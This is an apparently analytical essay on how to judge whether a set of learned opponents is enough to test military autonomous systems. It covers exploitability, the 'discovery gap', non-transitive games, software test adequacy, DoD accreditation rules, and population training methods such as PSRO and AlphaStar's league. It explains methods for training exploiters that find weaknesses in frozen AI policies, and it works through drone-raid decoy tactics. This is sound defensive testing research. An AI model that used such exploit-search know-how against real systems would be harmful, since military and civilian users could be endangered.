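# Diversity and exploitability of learned opponents as measures of test adequacy for military AI

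## Why beating a set of opponents may prove little

Military autonomy covers aircraft, drones, ground vehicles and command software that choose some of their own actions. Developers test much of it in simulation before they risk a real vehicle. Traditionally, a human operator or a script of hand-written rules controlled the simulated enemy. A newer practice is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to play the enemy by trial and error over many simulated engagements. Learned opponents are easy to produce in large numbers, and some of them fight in ways no scriptwriter thought of. They also make it harder to avoid the old question of which opponents, and how many, a system must face before a good result is evidence about an enemy it has not met.

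The US military has used learned systems in this way for some years. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, DARPA (2020), scheduled eight teams' algorithms to compete in the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air combat contest. The algorithms would fly first against five adversary AIs from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and then against one another, and the champion would face a human F-16 pilot. In June 2026, F-16s modified for autonomy testing were flying from Eglin Air Force Base, and DARPA plans to use them to test multiple AI agents in live flight.

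Researchers have since worked on the simulated enemy as well. DARPA's *Constructive Machine Learning Battles with Adversary Tactics* is a programme to generate enemy brigade behaviour that adapts to US forces in war games. The Automotive Research Center's *A3GENT*, a project with Army participation that began in 2025, responds to the concern that current simulations use scripted, predictable enemy forces, so AI systems never get a hard evaluation and may prove brittle in the field. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper, goes further and argues that validation under nominal conditions provides no evidence of how a model behaves once an adversary is present.

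### How the test works

The system under test is the autonomous system being evaluated. In a simulation, its behaviour is determined by a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that maps an agent's observations to actions or to probabilities of actions. Each opponent is also a policy, and the set of opponents is called the opponent population. Testers freeze the system's policy so that it cannot learn during the trial, then run many engagements against each opponent, varying the starting positions and the simulator's random events. They average the scores for each opponent and look at either the overall average or the worst single-opponent average.

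Opponent populations are often a by-product of training. In the air-combat simulator of *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents in the last stage of low-level training face opponents drawn at random from policies learned in the previous stage. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pursuers and the evader each train against a growing pool of frozen earlier versions of the other side. A tester who needs opponents quickly will naturally use such a pool.

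The strategy space is the set of all policies an opponent could follow in the simulation, whether or not anyone has found them. A population of opponents is a non-random and usually tiny sample of that space. Running more engagements against the same opponents makes each average more precise but adds no policies to the sample. Testers also cannot try every policy. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of decision points in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker as around 10^160, and a policy must specify what to do at every one a player might reach. The policies in a combat simulation with continuous movement are no easier to list.

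### A worked example

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of the problem. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose the system under test plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

The system's first test opponent always plays rock. The system draws when it plays rock, wins the quarter of rounds in which it plays paper and loses the quarter in which it plays scissors, so it breaks even on average. The second opponent always plays scissors. Against it, the system wins the half of rounds in which it plays rock and loses the quarter in which it plays paper, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. The system looks safe in this test because it loses to neither opponent on average.

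Then an opponent plays paper every time. The system loses the half of the rounds in which it plays rock and wins the quarter in which it plays scissors, so it loses an average of 0.25 points a round, or about 250 points over a thousand rounds. The first two match-ups showed no sign of this weakness, and running them for another million rounds would not have revealed it.

Always playing paper is the best response to this system, meaning the policy that scores highest against it. Testers can check this by hand. Any way of playing is a mixture of the three moves, and the system's average against a mixture lies between its averages against the individual moves, so no mixture can lower the system's average further than paper alone. In a large game, testers cannot do this check by hand, so they use an exploiter, a policy trained to beat one fixed opponent, as a stand-in for the true best response.

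The system's worst result in the test was 0, and its worst possible result is −0.25. The difference, 0.25 a round, is the discovery gap, which measures how much worse the system can do against the full strategy space than it did against the population. The term comes from *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026), which studies algorithms that solve a game by building up a population of strategies a few at a time. The paper splits the weakness of the resulting solution into what opponents already in the population can exploit and what opponents outside it could gain on top, which is never negative. It adds up both players' gains, but in a test of one frozen system only the opponent's gain matters. In the example, the split is 0 plus 0.25.

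Wang and colleagues also point out that an exact best-response calculation gives the size of the remaining gap. That doesn't help a tester much, because anyone who could calculate the exact best response to a combat system would hardly need a population of opponents.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The example contains three different numbers, and the literature on learned opponents uses similar words for all of them.

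The exploitability of the system under test is how much more a best response gains against it than the value of the game under perfect play. Perfect play means a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play has both sides choose each move a third of the time, and the value is zero. The best response to the system is paper, which gains 0.25 a round, so the system's exploitability is 0.25 regardless of which opponents were in the test.

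*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines the population exploitability of a set of opponents, in essence, as the exploitability of the best mixture of their policies. If the set contains only always-rock and always-scissors, the best mixture is two-thirds rock and one-third scissors. Because it contains no paper, it still loses an average of a third of a point per round to an enemy who knows the mixture. A low figure means that the opponents, taken together, could defend themselves well.

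The discovery gap depends on both the system and the population of opponents it is tested against. In the example, the gap equals the system's exploitability only because the worst result in the test was a draw, which is also the value of the game. With a different population, the same system can have a discovery gap that differs from its exploitability.

| Opponents in the test | System's worst score | System's exploitability | Population exploitability | Discovery gap |
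|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock, always scissors | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Always scissors | +0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Always paper | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| One player mixing all three moves evenly | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always rock, always paper, always scissors | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The third and fourth rows matter most. Always-paper loses every round to scissors, yet it is a perfect test of this system. The even mixture, which no player can beat, reveals no flaw in the system. So a tester who chooses the strongest available opponents may well miss the ones that would expose a system's flaws.

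Timbers and colleagues found the same effect in small card and dice games. They matched CFR+, an algorithm that computes near-perfect play, against an agent they had trained with an ordinary reinforcement-learning method and knew to be weak. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, CFR+ won only 30% of the reward that a best response to that agent could have won; in Liar's Dice it won 87%. They attributed the shortfall to CFR+ playing an equilibrium strategy, which is designed to be safe against every opponent rather than to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes.

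The gap can also change when the system changes but the opponents stay the same. Suppose a second system plays paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Its strongest opponent is always-scissors, which was already in the original test, so the same two opponents leave no gap for this system. A software update that changes a system's behaviour can therefore make an adequate test inadequate, or the reverse, even if the opponents stay the same.

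Measuring exploitability requires knowing the value of the game, which may be unknown in a lopsided engagement. A single air-defence battery facing fifty drones might lose even with perfect play, in which case a heavy loss would not indicate a flaw. The discovery gap compares two scores of the same system, so it can be measured without knowing that value. Worst-case figures are also coarse. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) observes that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, though the first is clearly the better player. Results against a pool of opponents distinguish the two programs, but depend heavily on which opponents are in the pool.

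### When strength does not carry over

This would matter less if opponents could be ranked by strength. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls a game transitive when each agent has a rating and the result of any match is the difference between the two ratings. In such a game, a system that beats a strong opponent also beats all weaker ones. The test may still lack a stronger opponent, but the tester at least knows to look for one.

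Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, yet scissors beats paper. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is the better move. Balduzzi and colleagues use this example to warn that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle the observer has only partly seen, and that a finite population supports no strong conclusion about the full game without further assumptions. They also prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and add that few games are purely one or the other.

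To test policies before release, Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, treat opponents as test cases and look for a small set that predicts the results of a much larger one. They accept that beating a skilled opponent implies beating an unskilled one, but argue that in complicated domains the relations between policies are intransitive, so the test cases have to be varied. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) also calls for variety, because when strategies beat one another in cycles, results against a single type of opponent cannot establish how strong a strategy is.

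Cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors are, in one sense, very common in more serious games. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each beating the one before it and the first beating the last. In their proof, two strategies use early moves, made before the result is settled, as a code to identify each other, and then win or lose as the cycle requires. As Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge, no sensible player behaves like this. Their broader hypothesis is that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with many cycles at middling skill and few near the top, and data from nine games fit it. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) gives some support. It reports high non-transitivity among players rated from 1300 to 1700, and suggests this as one reason why people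 get stuck at that level.

Trained policies that look impressive may not be near the summit of the spinning top. If cycles thin out there, a population of opponents at that level should leave less undiscovered, but weaker populations may not offer the same assurance. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves mention the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that froze policies trained by several methods, two of which use whole populations of opponents, and trained a new exploiter against each. The exploiter beat the population-trained policies between 88% and 97% of the time, depending on the method and the side it played. The experiment covered only one environment and three training runs per method, but it shows that population-trained policies can still have substantial weaknesses.

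### When may testing stop?

Software testing has a version of this problem, because a program accepts more inputs than anyone can try and an untried input may break it. Edsger Dijkstra concluded in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove their absence. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) partly disagreed in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proving that a properly structured test can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their argument depended on the criterion that defines a thorough test. Their work is the origin of test adequacy, the question of whether a set of tests is sufficient to support the conclusion drawn from it.

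*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) sets out the two properties that such a criterion needs. It is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict on a program, and valid if, for every error in the program, some test set that satisfies it reveals the error. If a criterion has both properties, a program that passes any one of these test sets has no errors, because validity means that an error would make at least one of them fail, and reliability means that the rest would then fail too.

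The two properties carry over fairly easily to opponents. Suppose the rock-heavy system passes a test if it does not lose on average to any opponent in the test. The criterion "any two different single-move opponents" allows a test with rock and scissors, which the system passes, and one with rock and paper, which it fails. The criterion is valid because at least one test that satisfies it exposes the weakness, but it is unreliable because the result depends on which pair is chosen. "One opponent that nobody can exploit" is reliable but not valid, because every test that satisfies it ends in a draw on average and misses the weakness. "All three single-move opponents" is both reliable and valid, which is possible only because the game is so small.

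Zhu and colleagues report that researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion has both properties for programs in general, and the field turned to workable approximations. One familiar approximation is statement coverage, which requires the tests to execute every statement in the program at least once. Another is mutation adequacy, in which testers plant artificial faults and count how many the tests catch. Either can serve as a measurement, such as 80% of statements executed, or as a stopping rule once somebody picks a threshold. The stopping rule is still central to the idea, and *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) describes adequacy as a rule for deciding reasonably when and where to stop.

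The approximations have no firm link to the reliability of the software. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that running every statement, or even every path through a program, is usually not enough. Two decades later, Zhu and colleagues wrote that the exact relationship between a criterion and the reliability of software that passes it was still unclear. They also noted that testing commonly stops when the money or time runs out. A high score on any proposed measure of an opponent population must likewise imply something about the system being tested, beyond the effort that went into the opponents.

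### What accreditation is

In the US armed forces, a simulation needs official approval before its results can support a decision. Instruction 5000.61 (US Department of Defense, 2024) divides the work into three parts. Verification checks that the simulation matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation officially certifies that it is acceptable for a specific purpose. The department requires a detailed statement of that purpose, including the class of problems, how the user will apply the simulation and what kind of output it will produce. Accreditation covers only that purpose, and it does not approve the weapon or vehicle being tested in the simulation.

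The instruction does not mention learned opponents, but its terms are broad enough to include them. It covers models and their associated data as well as whole simulations, and a policy that plays the enemy is a model of an enemy force. Opponents are therefore part of what the department accredits, and replacing them changes what it accredited. For models of non-US forces, the Defense Intelligence Agency is the final validation authority. A simulator with flawless flight physics may be a fine tool for studying flight, but if its enemies never use one of the strategies available to them, it is a poor tool for establishing that an aircraft survives combat.

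### Three views and four questions

There are three competing views of what makes a set of opponents adequate for testing. The first is that the set should represent the forces and tactics that a real enemy has or is likely to have. The second is that the opponents should differ enough that a system cannot pass by countering only a few of them. The third is that a test is adequate only if a determined search for a more damaging opponent has found none.

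Four questions are in dispute. Does a varied population of opponents protect a system against an opponent outside that population? When a search finds no exploit, is the system sound, or was the search too weak? Which exploits found in simulation should count against the system because a real adversary could use them? Could any of these measures serve as a criterion for accrediting a simulation?

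## The case for opponents that represent the known threat

A commander about to send an autonomous system into battle wants to know how it will perform against the enemy it will meet. Defence testers have traditionally chosen opponents to answer that question. They build stand-ins from what intelligence agencies know about an enemy's equipment, numbers and tactics, then check the stand-ins against that intelligence.

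US policy requires test opponents to represent the known threat. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), testers must use the latest intelligence and cover the full range of threats expected during a system's life, including AI-based ones. The Defense Acquisition University's guidance, *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, adds that a test plan should explain how testers will demonstrate performance against the threats in a document that an intelligence agency has validated. Anyone who questions the choice of opponent can then trace it to a named threat.

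Suppose an air-defence system stops 95% of attacks by one kind of opponent and 40% of attacks by another. Its expected performance depends on how often each kind will appear, which testers can estimate only from knowledge of the enemy. If each test opponent can be traced to a known threat, testers also know which results are out of date and which tests to repeat when the enemy replaces its missiles. And a failure against a missile the enemy owns gives developers a reason to spend money on a fix, while a failure against an invented one may not.

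Realistic tests also expose faults. Raymond O'Toole, then acting Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), writes in the *Director's Introduction* to his office's fiscal 2024 report that the conditions of operational tests routinely reveal new vulnerabilities and failure modes. The office independently reviews the Pentagon's weapon tests. O'Toole gives no figures, but points to the F-35 fighter. Testers could not assemble a dense enough set of threats for it in open air, so they used a simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment, which he calls critical to an adequate test.

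### How testers validate a simulated enemy

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.102, 2024) gives the detailed procedure. It applies to simulations whose results are used in place of required live data, and its examples include threat models, a category that would include learned opponents.

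Planning starts with the intended use of the simulation. For a system that defends a depot with interceptor drones, this might be to estimate what share of an attacking drone raid the system stops. The planners then list the response variables, which are the quantities they will compare between the simulation and live data, such as the share of attackers stopped. If they also need to check the simulated enemy itself, the list should include its behavior, such as how far apart its drones fly and when they turn back.

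The planners next describe the factors, which are the conditions that testers will vary. They must also describe any condition they will hold fixed or leave out if it could significantly influence the results, because a model may be valid under some conditions and not others. The body that will accredit the simulation sets its acceptance criteria at the beginning, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate, so that it is harder to relax them after seeing the results.

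The manual recommends techniques such as space-filling designs for deciding where to test, which spread a limited number of test points across the whole range of conditions. One common version, the Latin hypercube, divides each factor's range into as many bands as there are runs and uses every band exactly once. With eight runs and raids of 1 to 16 drones, one run would have 1 or 2 drones, another 3 or 4, and so on. Altitude and the other factors would also be divided into eight bands each, with one band used per run.

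Testers can use power analysis to estimate the smallest number of live trials that is likely to reveal an effect of a given size. Suppose the simulator predicts that the system will win 90% of its engagements, and the true figure is 80%. If testers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching the error, they need roughly 85 live engagements.

These calculations account only for chance. The manual distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which more samples can reduce, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from a constant error that more samples cannot reduce. If the simulated enemy lacks a tactic that the real one has, the resulting error is systematic. Likewise, 85 engagements against the wrong enemy do not narrow the discovery gap.

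The rule that testers may not validate a model with data used to create, fit or train it applies directly to learned opponents. A policy trained to imitate fifty recorded enemy sorties may reproduce those fifty well and still behave quite unlike the enemy on the next one, so testers have to hold some recordings back. This is much harder with twelve recordings than with thousands. An opponent trained only against copies of itself uses no recordings, so all of them remain available for validation, but nothing in its training pushes it to resemble the enemy.

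The manual also restricts extrapolation, the use of a simulation under conditions for which there are no live data. Testers should collect live data in a way that minimizes extrapolation. Where they have none, they can use alternatives such as sensitivity analysis, comparison with a more detailed model, or expert review, and they must discuss the results in light of the simulation's limitations. The lack of live data may prevent accreditation.

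An engineer who has measured an aircraft's drag at several speeds can often use physical law to calculate it at another, but no comparable law connects what an enemy does in one situation to what it will do in the next. DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation* (2016), which the manual replaced, listed threat considerations, physical effects and timelines among the things that separate one domain of validity from another. On that reading, testers who have validated a simulation only with enemies that attack head-on may have to validate it again before using it with enemies that send decoys.

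### Who validates and who accredits

Intelligence officials make the final decision on whether a simulated enemy is accurate, and testers decide whether it is good enough for the test. DoD Instruction 5000.61 gives the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) authority over models of non-US forces and each military department the same authority over models of its own forces. Under Manual 5000.102, operational test agencies accredit simulations for operational tests, and separate organisations accredit them for live-fire tests, which examine how well a system survives attack and how much damage it can do.

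Older guidance makes the same division in more detail. DOT&E's *M&S for Test and Evaluation*, which cites the 2009 version of Instruction 5000.61, applies the DIA director's authority over threat models to programmes under special oversight. DOT&E approves the validation reports through the Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA), an office it runs jointly with the DIA, and the test agencies accredit the models. DOT&E's *Threat Representation Guidance 3.0* makes each service responsible for comparing the attributes of the real threat with those of its stand-in. DOT&E monitors that comparison and approves the use of the stand-in through the test plan.

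The 2024 instruction does not limit the DIA director's authority to oversight programmes. It does not mention TETRA, but TETRA has kept its role. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, the office leads the verification, validation and certification of threat stand-ins, and in fiscal 2025 it oversaw 14 validation efforts, including work for the F-35 and the B-21 bomber.

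In the same year, TETRA finished 20 models of radio-frequency, infrared and electro-optical threats and more than 50 high-fidelity models for electronic warfare. These appear to be mainly models of equipment. Analysts can measure a radar's frequencies and scan rate, sometimes on captured hardware, and compare them with the model's, but they have no equivalent way to measure a commander's next decision. TETRA also assesses enemy tactics and is developing AI-driven threat models for testing electronic-warfare systems. Those models will be harder to validate if the real equipment changes its behaviour as it learns.

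### What a designed experiment covers

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) applies this way of thinking to autonomy. It defines coverage as "the spectrum of input conditions under which the system is understood". A test is adequate if it samples those conditions thoroughly. Threats and the actions an adversary may take form one group of conditions, and the others are weather, terrain, background clutter, and teammates.

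A small experiment shows the strengths of this approach. The testers run the depot defence, with its interceptor drones, against raids that vary in three factors. A raid has 4 or 12 drones, flies high or low, and either jams the defender's radio links or does not. Testing all eight combinations is called a full factorial design. The invented results below give the share of attackers stopped.

| Raid size | Altitude | Jamming off | Jamming on |
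|---|---|---|---|
| 4 drones | High | 95% | 90% |
| 4 drones | Low | 90% | 85% |
| 12 drones | High | 85% | 65% |
| 12 drones | Low | 80% | 60% |

The larger raid lowers the system's performance by 10 percentage points without jamming and by 25 with it. Testers who changed one factor at a time would have missed this. Starting from the easiest case, they would have seen performance fall 10 points with the larger raid and 5 with jamming, and predicted 80% for the two together at high altitude, but the actual result is 65%. Statisticians call this an interaction, and finding interactions is one of the main reasons to use a factorial design.

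The design also needs fewer runs than testing each factor separately, because every run provides information about all three. If the testers run 50 engagements for each combination, they can compare 200 with jamming against 200 without, then regroup the same 400 engagements to compare large raids with small ones. Two groups of 200 are about enough to tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one.

Full factorial designs grow quickly, however. Thirty factors with two settings each make about a billion combinations, and forty make about a trillion, which is the range the Department of Defense gives for the conditions an autonomous system could easily encounter. Its guidebook recommends running large batches of cheap, fast simulations first and using the results to choose a few conditions for expensive, realistic tests. Testers can also run a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations, on the assumption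 that effects needing four or five factors to coincide are rare or small. That assumption is often reasonable for weather and terrain, but an enemy may deliberately look for a rare combination that the design left out.

### An opponent that reacts

Suppose the testers add the attack route as a fourth factor, set to north or south, and the system does equally well on both. Then an enemy sends two drones from the north, waits for the interceptors to leave the depot, and sends the other ten from the south. Neither setting describes this attack, because the testers fixed the route before the engagement began, while the enemy goes where the interceptors are not, so its route depends on what the system does during the engagement.

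Once somebody has thought of the decoy attack, the testers can add it as a third setting. They could also make the opponent's policy a factor, with each policy in the opponent population as a level. This design is legitimate, but it loses much of the original's efficiency. Raid size is a number, so results for 4 and 12 drones support a reasonable estimate for 8. A decoy attack and a massed attack have no such midpoint, and results against both may reveal little about a third policy. An average over the policies can also hide poor results against the one that matters. DOT&E's list of common simulation pitfalls includes the similar mistake of averaging validation results across conditions without discussing where the model is and isn't valid.

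There are also far too many policies to list as levels. An enemy that chooses whether to advance or wait at ten moments in an engagement has 2^10, or 1,024, possible scripts if it ignores the defender. If it can see which of four formations the defender is in at each moment, but has no memory of earlier moments, it needs a choice for each of 40 situations. That gives 2^40 policies, or about 1.1 trillion, which is as many as the combinations of forty two-level factors.

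Adding a level called "best response" would not solve this either. The best response depends on the system under test, so the same level would represent a different enemy in each test.

The same difficulty may explain why the Department of Defense does not list adversarial testing, in which simulated enemy forces and AI probe the system for weaknesses, as a method for addressing test adequacy and coverage. In the guidebook's matrix of challenges in testing autonomous systems and methods that help address them, the department marks designed experiments, simulation, formal verification and automated searches for outliers, among others, for that challenge. It marks adversarial testing for five other challenges, including exploitable vulnerabilities and components whose inner workings testers cannot inspect.

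The guidebook doesn't explain the blank cell, which is only weak evidence that it rejects adversarial testing as a way to improve coverage. Elsewhere it recommends adversarial testing for systematically probing the space of conditions for failures. It also counts testing after a system enters service as helping coverage, including testing by red teams, who deliberately try to make the system fail. Still, the blank is consistent with the guidebook's definition of coverage. If coverage is how much of the space the tests have sampled, a search that finds the one fatal attack adds only one sampled point out of trillions.

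### Scarce and falsified intelligence

The main objection to this approach is that testers do not know the enemy well enough to represent it. The Department of Defense concedes much of this in its guidebook. It says that data on how US adversaries would behave in a future conflict are unavailable, and that those adversaries actively conceal their plans, capabilities and tactics and mislead American observers. It also warns that misconceptions about the enemy may produce autonomous systems that do not work.

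Deception is a worse problem than scarce data when testers estimate how an enemy will fight. With few observations, testers can still work out how uncertain their estimate is, but a deceptive enemy biases the estimate in a direction it chooses. If the enemy never uses its best tactic in peacetime exercises, the recordings will be consistent with one another but omit the tactic that matters most. More recordings of the same kind will only make testers more confident in the wrong estimate.

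Even an accurate record of a weapon can mislead testers, because forces find new uses for old weapons. The guidebook's example is the American GBU-12 laser-guided bomb. Designers built it to destroy static targets such as buildings, but its users later worked out techniques for hitting moving vehicles. A foreign tester who had modelled the bomb from its design purpose would have missed the threat to moving vehicles, even with an accurate description of the hardware.

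The enemy can also change its behaviour in response to the system under test. The rock-paper-scissors player from the earlier example favours rock. Suppose intelligence has correctly established that the enemy, in response to older systems, plays rock 60% of the time, scissors 40%, and never paper. The system breaks even against rock and gains 0.25 a round against scissors, so testers predict an average gain of 0.1 a round. That prediction holds until the enemy notices how often the system plays rock and switches to paper, after which the system loses 0.25 a round.

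Better intelligence would help counter enemy concealment and could expose some deceptions. But it cannot include the enemy's reaction to a system the enemy has not yet seen. This seems to me a more serious problem for autonomous systems than concealment or deception, because a frozen policy will keep making the same mistake for as long as the enemy chooses to exploit it.

### Why an opponent needs limits

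Defenders of the tradition can accept all of this and ask what testers should do instead. If opponents need not resemble anyone, testers can use any opponent the simulator allows. An opponent that knew the position of every interceptor, reacted within a millisecond and never ran out of drones would beat almost any defence. Suppose one candidate system stops 85% of a realistic raid and another stops 60%. Both might stop none of this opponent's drones, and the test would then give a buyer no way to choose between them and developers no way to tell whether an update had improved either one.

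Such an opponent would also be impossible to validate in the usual sense. DoD Instruction 5000.61 ties validation to a referent, a codified body of knowledge about the thing the model represents. For a model of a missile, the referent might be flight measurements and intelligence on its design. A policy from an unrestricted search represents no real enemy, so it has no referent to be compared with. The guidebook lists a related weakness of adversarial testing, that its assumptions about the enemy may not fully represent real threats.

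This is a good argument for limiting the opponent, but it does not show that the opponent should be limited to the enemy's known tactics. The absurd opponent wins through impossible knowledge, speed and numbers. The decoy attack needs only twelve ordinary drones and some patience, so an enemy that owns the drones can carry it out even if no analyst has ever seen it do so.

Intelligence is usually more reliable about an enemy's equipment than about its decisions. Analysts can examine captured equipment, count launchers and estimate how far a drone can fly. An enemy can falsify some of this evidence too, but it cannot make a drone fly further than its battery allows. Testers could use these estimates to limit the opponent's capabilities while leaving its tactics open. They would then have to find tactics that no intelligence report describes.

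## The case for a varied population, and how such populations are trained

Intelligence reports describe tactics that an enemy has already used or practised, but nobody can list all the tactics an enemy could use. Supporters of varied opponents therefore propose using learning algorithms to generate many opponents that fight in different ways, and testing the system against all of them. A system that has only one good counter should then fail against at least one of these opponents.

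Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) state the aim most ambitiously in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, writing that it can be critical to identify every possible attack strategy so that defenders can judge how safe a system is now. Five of the eight authors work at armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency.

Most other researchers began varying the opponents because of failures in training. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies that learn side by side overfit to one another and then do worse with policies they have not trained with. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained four simulated drone racers together. The racers avoided collisions almost perfectly because they had settled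 on racing lines that happened to fit together. When the researchers raced each policy against copies of itself, the average share of the race completed dropped to about 60%. A tester who used only the training partners as opponents would have missed this problem.

Researchers developed population-building methods to train strong players or to solve games. Testers can use the resulting opponents, but those goals determine which opponents the methods find and keep.

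### Self-play and fictitious play

In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of its current policy, so nobody has to supply an opponent, and the copy improves whenever the agent does. Self-play learns quickly in chess and Go. However, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, warn that self-play may cycle through strategies indefinitely without making progress.

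Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of this cycle. An agent that plays rock trains against a copy of itself and learns to play paper. It then learns scissors to beat paper, and rock again to beat scissors. Each change improves its play against the latest opponent, but after three changes the agent is back where it began. A developer who saved a copy at each stage would at least have opponents covering all three moves. In a larger game, the cycle might pass through only three tactics out of thousands, and more training would only add copies of the same three.

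George Brown proposed a remedy, fictitious play, in 1951. In its current form, an agent responds to an equal mixture of all earlier policies, not just the latest one. Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown's version updated the players' beliefs in a slightly different order.

Suppose the history contains one rock. The best response is paper, so the history becomes one rock and one paper. Self-play would now switch to scissors. But against an even mixture of rock and paper, scissors breaks even and paper gains half a point on average, so fictitious play plays paper again. If it switches whenever two moves tie, then after 96 moves the history holds 31 rocks, 32 papers and 33 scissors, close to perfect play. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of past moves always approaches an equilibrium.

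Those 96 entries contain only three different opponents. Lanctot and colleagues make the general criticism that fictitious play can keep generating the same best response. The agent also wastes practice on opponents it beats nearly every time.

### Double oracle and PSRO

The double oracle algorithm keeps a short list of strategies for each player and adds only strategies that are not already on it. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) used the example of a robot that plans a path while an adversary places sensors to detect it. McMahan (2006) acknowledges in *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* that DARPA helped fund this line of work.

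The algorithm first solves the small game in which each side may use only the options on its own list, which gives a mixture of paths and a mixture of sensor layouts. It then searches all possible paths for the best response to the sensor mixture, and all possible layouts for the best response to the path mixture. It adds both to the lists and repeats until neither search finds an improvement. The mixtures are then an equilibrium of the full game. The algorithm is named after these two searches, since an "oracle" here is any procedure that returns a best response.

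The lists often stay short, because the equilibria of many games use few strategies. But in the worst case, the algorithm has to list every strategy. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) proved that it can need exponentially many steps in two broad classes of games with several moves. In one of them, this is true no matter how the algorithm breaks ties between equally good choices.

Lanctot and colleagues extended double oracle to games too large for an exact search. Their method, policy-space response oracles or PSRO, uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response. In its simplest form, with one population that serves both sides, the procedure is:

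```
start with one policy in the population
repeat until the budget runs out:
    play every policy in the population against every other
    write the average scores in a payoff table
    use the table to choose a mixture of the policies
    train a new policy to score highly against that mixture
    add the new policy to the population
```

One iteration is easy to work through by hand. Take the two opponents from the first rock-paper-scissors test as the starting population. The payoff table gives the score of the policy in each row:

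| | Against always-rock | Against always-scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +1 |
| Always scissors | −1 | 0 |

Rock does at least as well as scissors in both columns, so the equilibrium of this small game is to play rock every time. Training then looks for the best response to pure rock. Against rock, rock scores 0, scissors −1 and paper +1, so PSRO adds paper. This finds the opponent that exposes the rock-heavy system without anyone having to propose it. Once all three moves are in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can gain anything against that mix, so the process stops.

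The result depends on the starting population. Lanctot and colleagues start PSRO from a policy that acts at random. In rock-paper-scissors, no new policy can beat random play on average, so a developer who stops when the gains reach zero would stop immediately. The population would then be a single opponent that draws on average with the rock-heavy system and doesn't expose its weakness. PSRO aims for a population that is hard to beat, while a tester needs one with a member that can beat the system under test.

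The rule for choosing the mixture is the part that developers vary most. Lanctot and colleagues show that several older methods are PSRO with a particular rule:

| Method | What the new policy trains against |
|---|---|
| Independent learning | The opponent's policy as it currently stands |
| Iterated best response | The latest finished policy only |
| Fictitious play | All earlier policies equally |
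| Double oracle | The equilibrium of the payoff table |

They were also dissatisfied with the equilibrium rule, because policies trained only against equilibria learn nothing about parts of the game that no equilibrium reaches. They therefore guarantee every policy some weight in the mixture. If 40% of the weight were shared equally among ten policies, for example, each would receive at least 4%. This keeps a poor but unusual opponent from losing all influence on training.

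### AlphaStar's league

The best-known population of learned opponents comes from AlphaStar, which Vinyals and colleagues built at DeepMind to play StarCraft II. In this strategy game, players run an economy, scout for an enemy they can only partly see, and command hundreds of units. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. It was trained by a method called league training, which gives agents different roles.

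The developers wanted the main agents to become good all-round players. These agents spend 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against past players of every kind. The other 15% goes to old versions they can no longer beat and to past exploiters. If no such opponents exist, those games also go to self-play.

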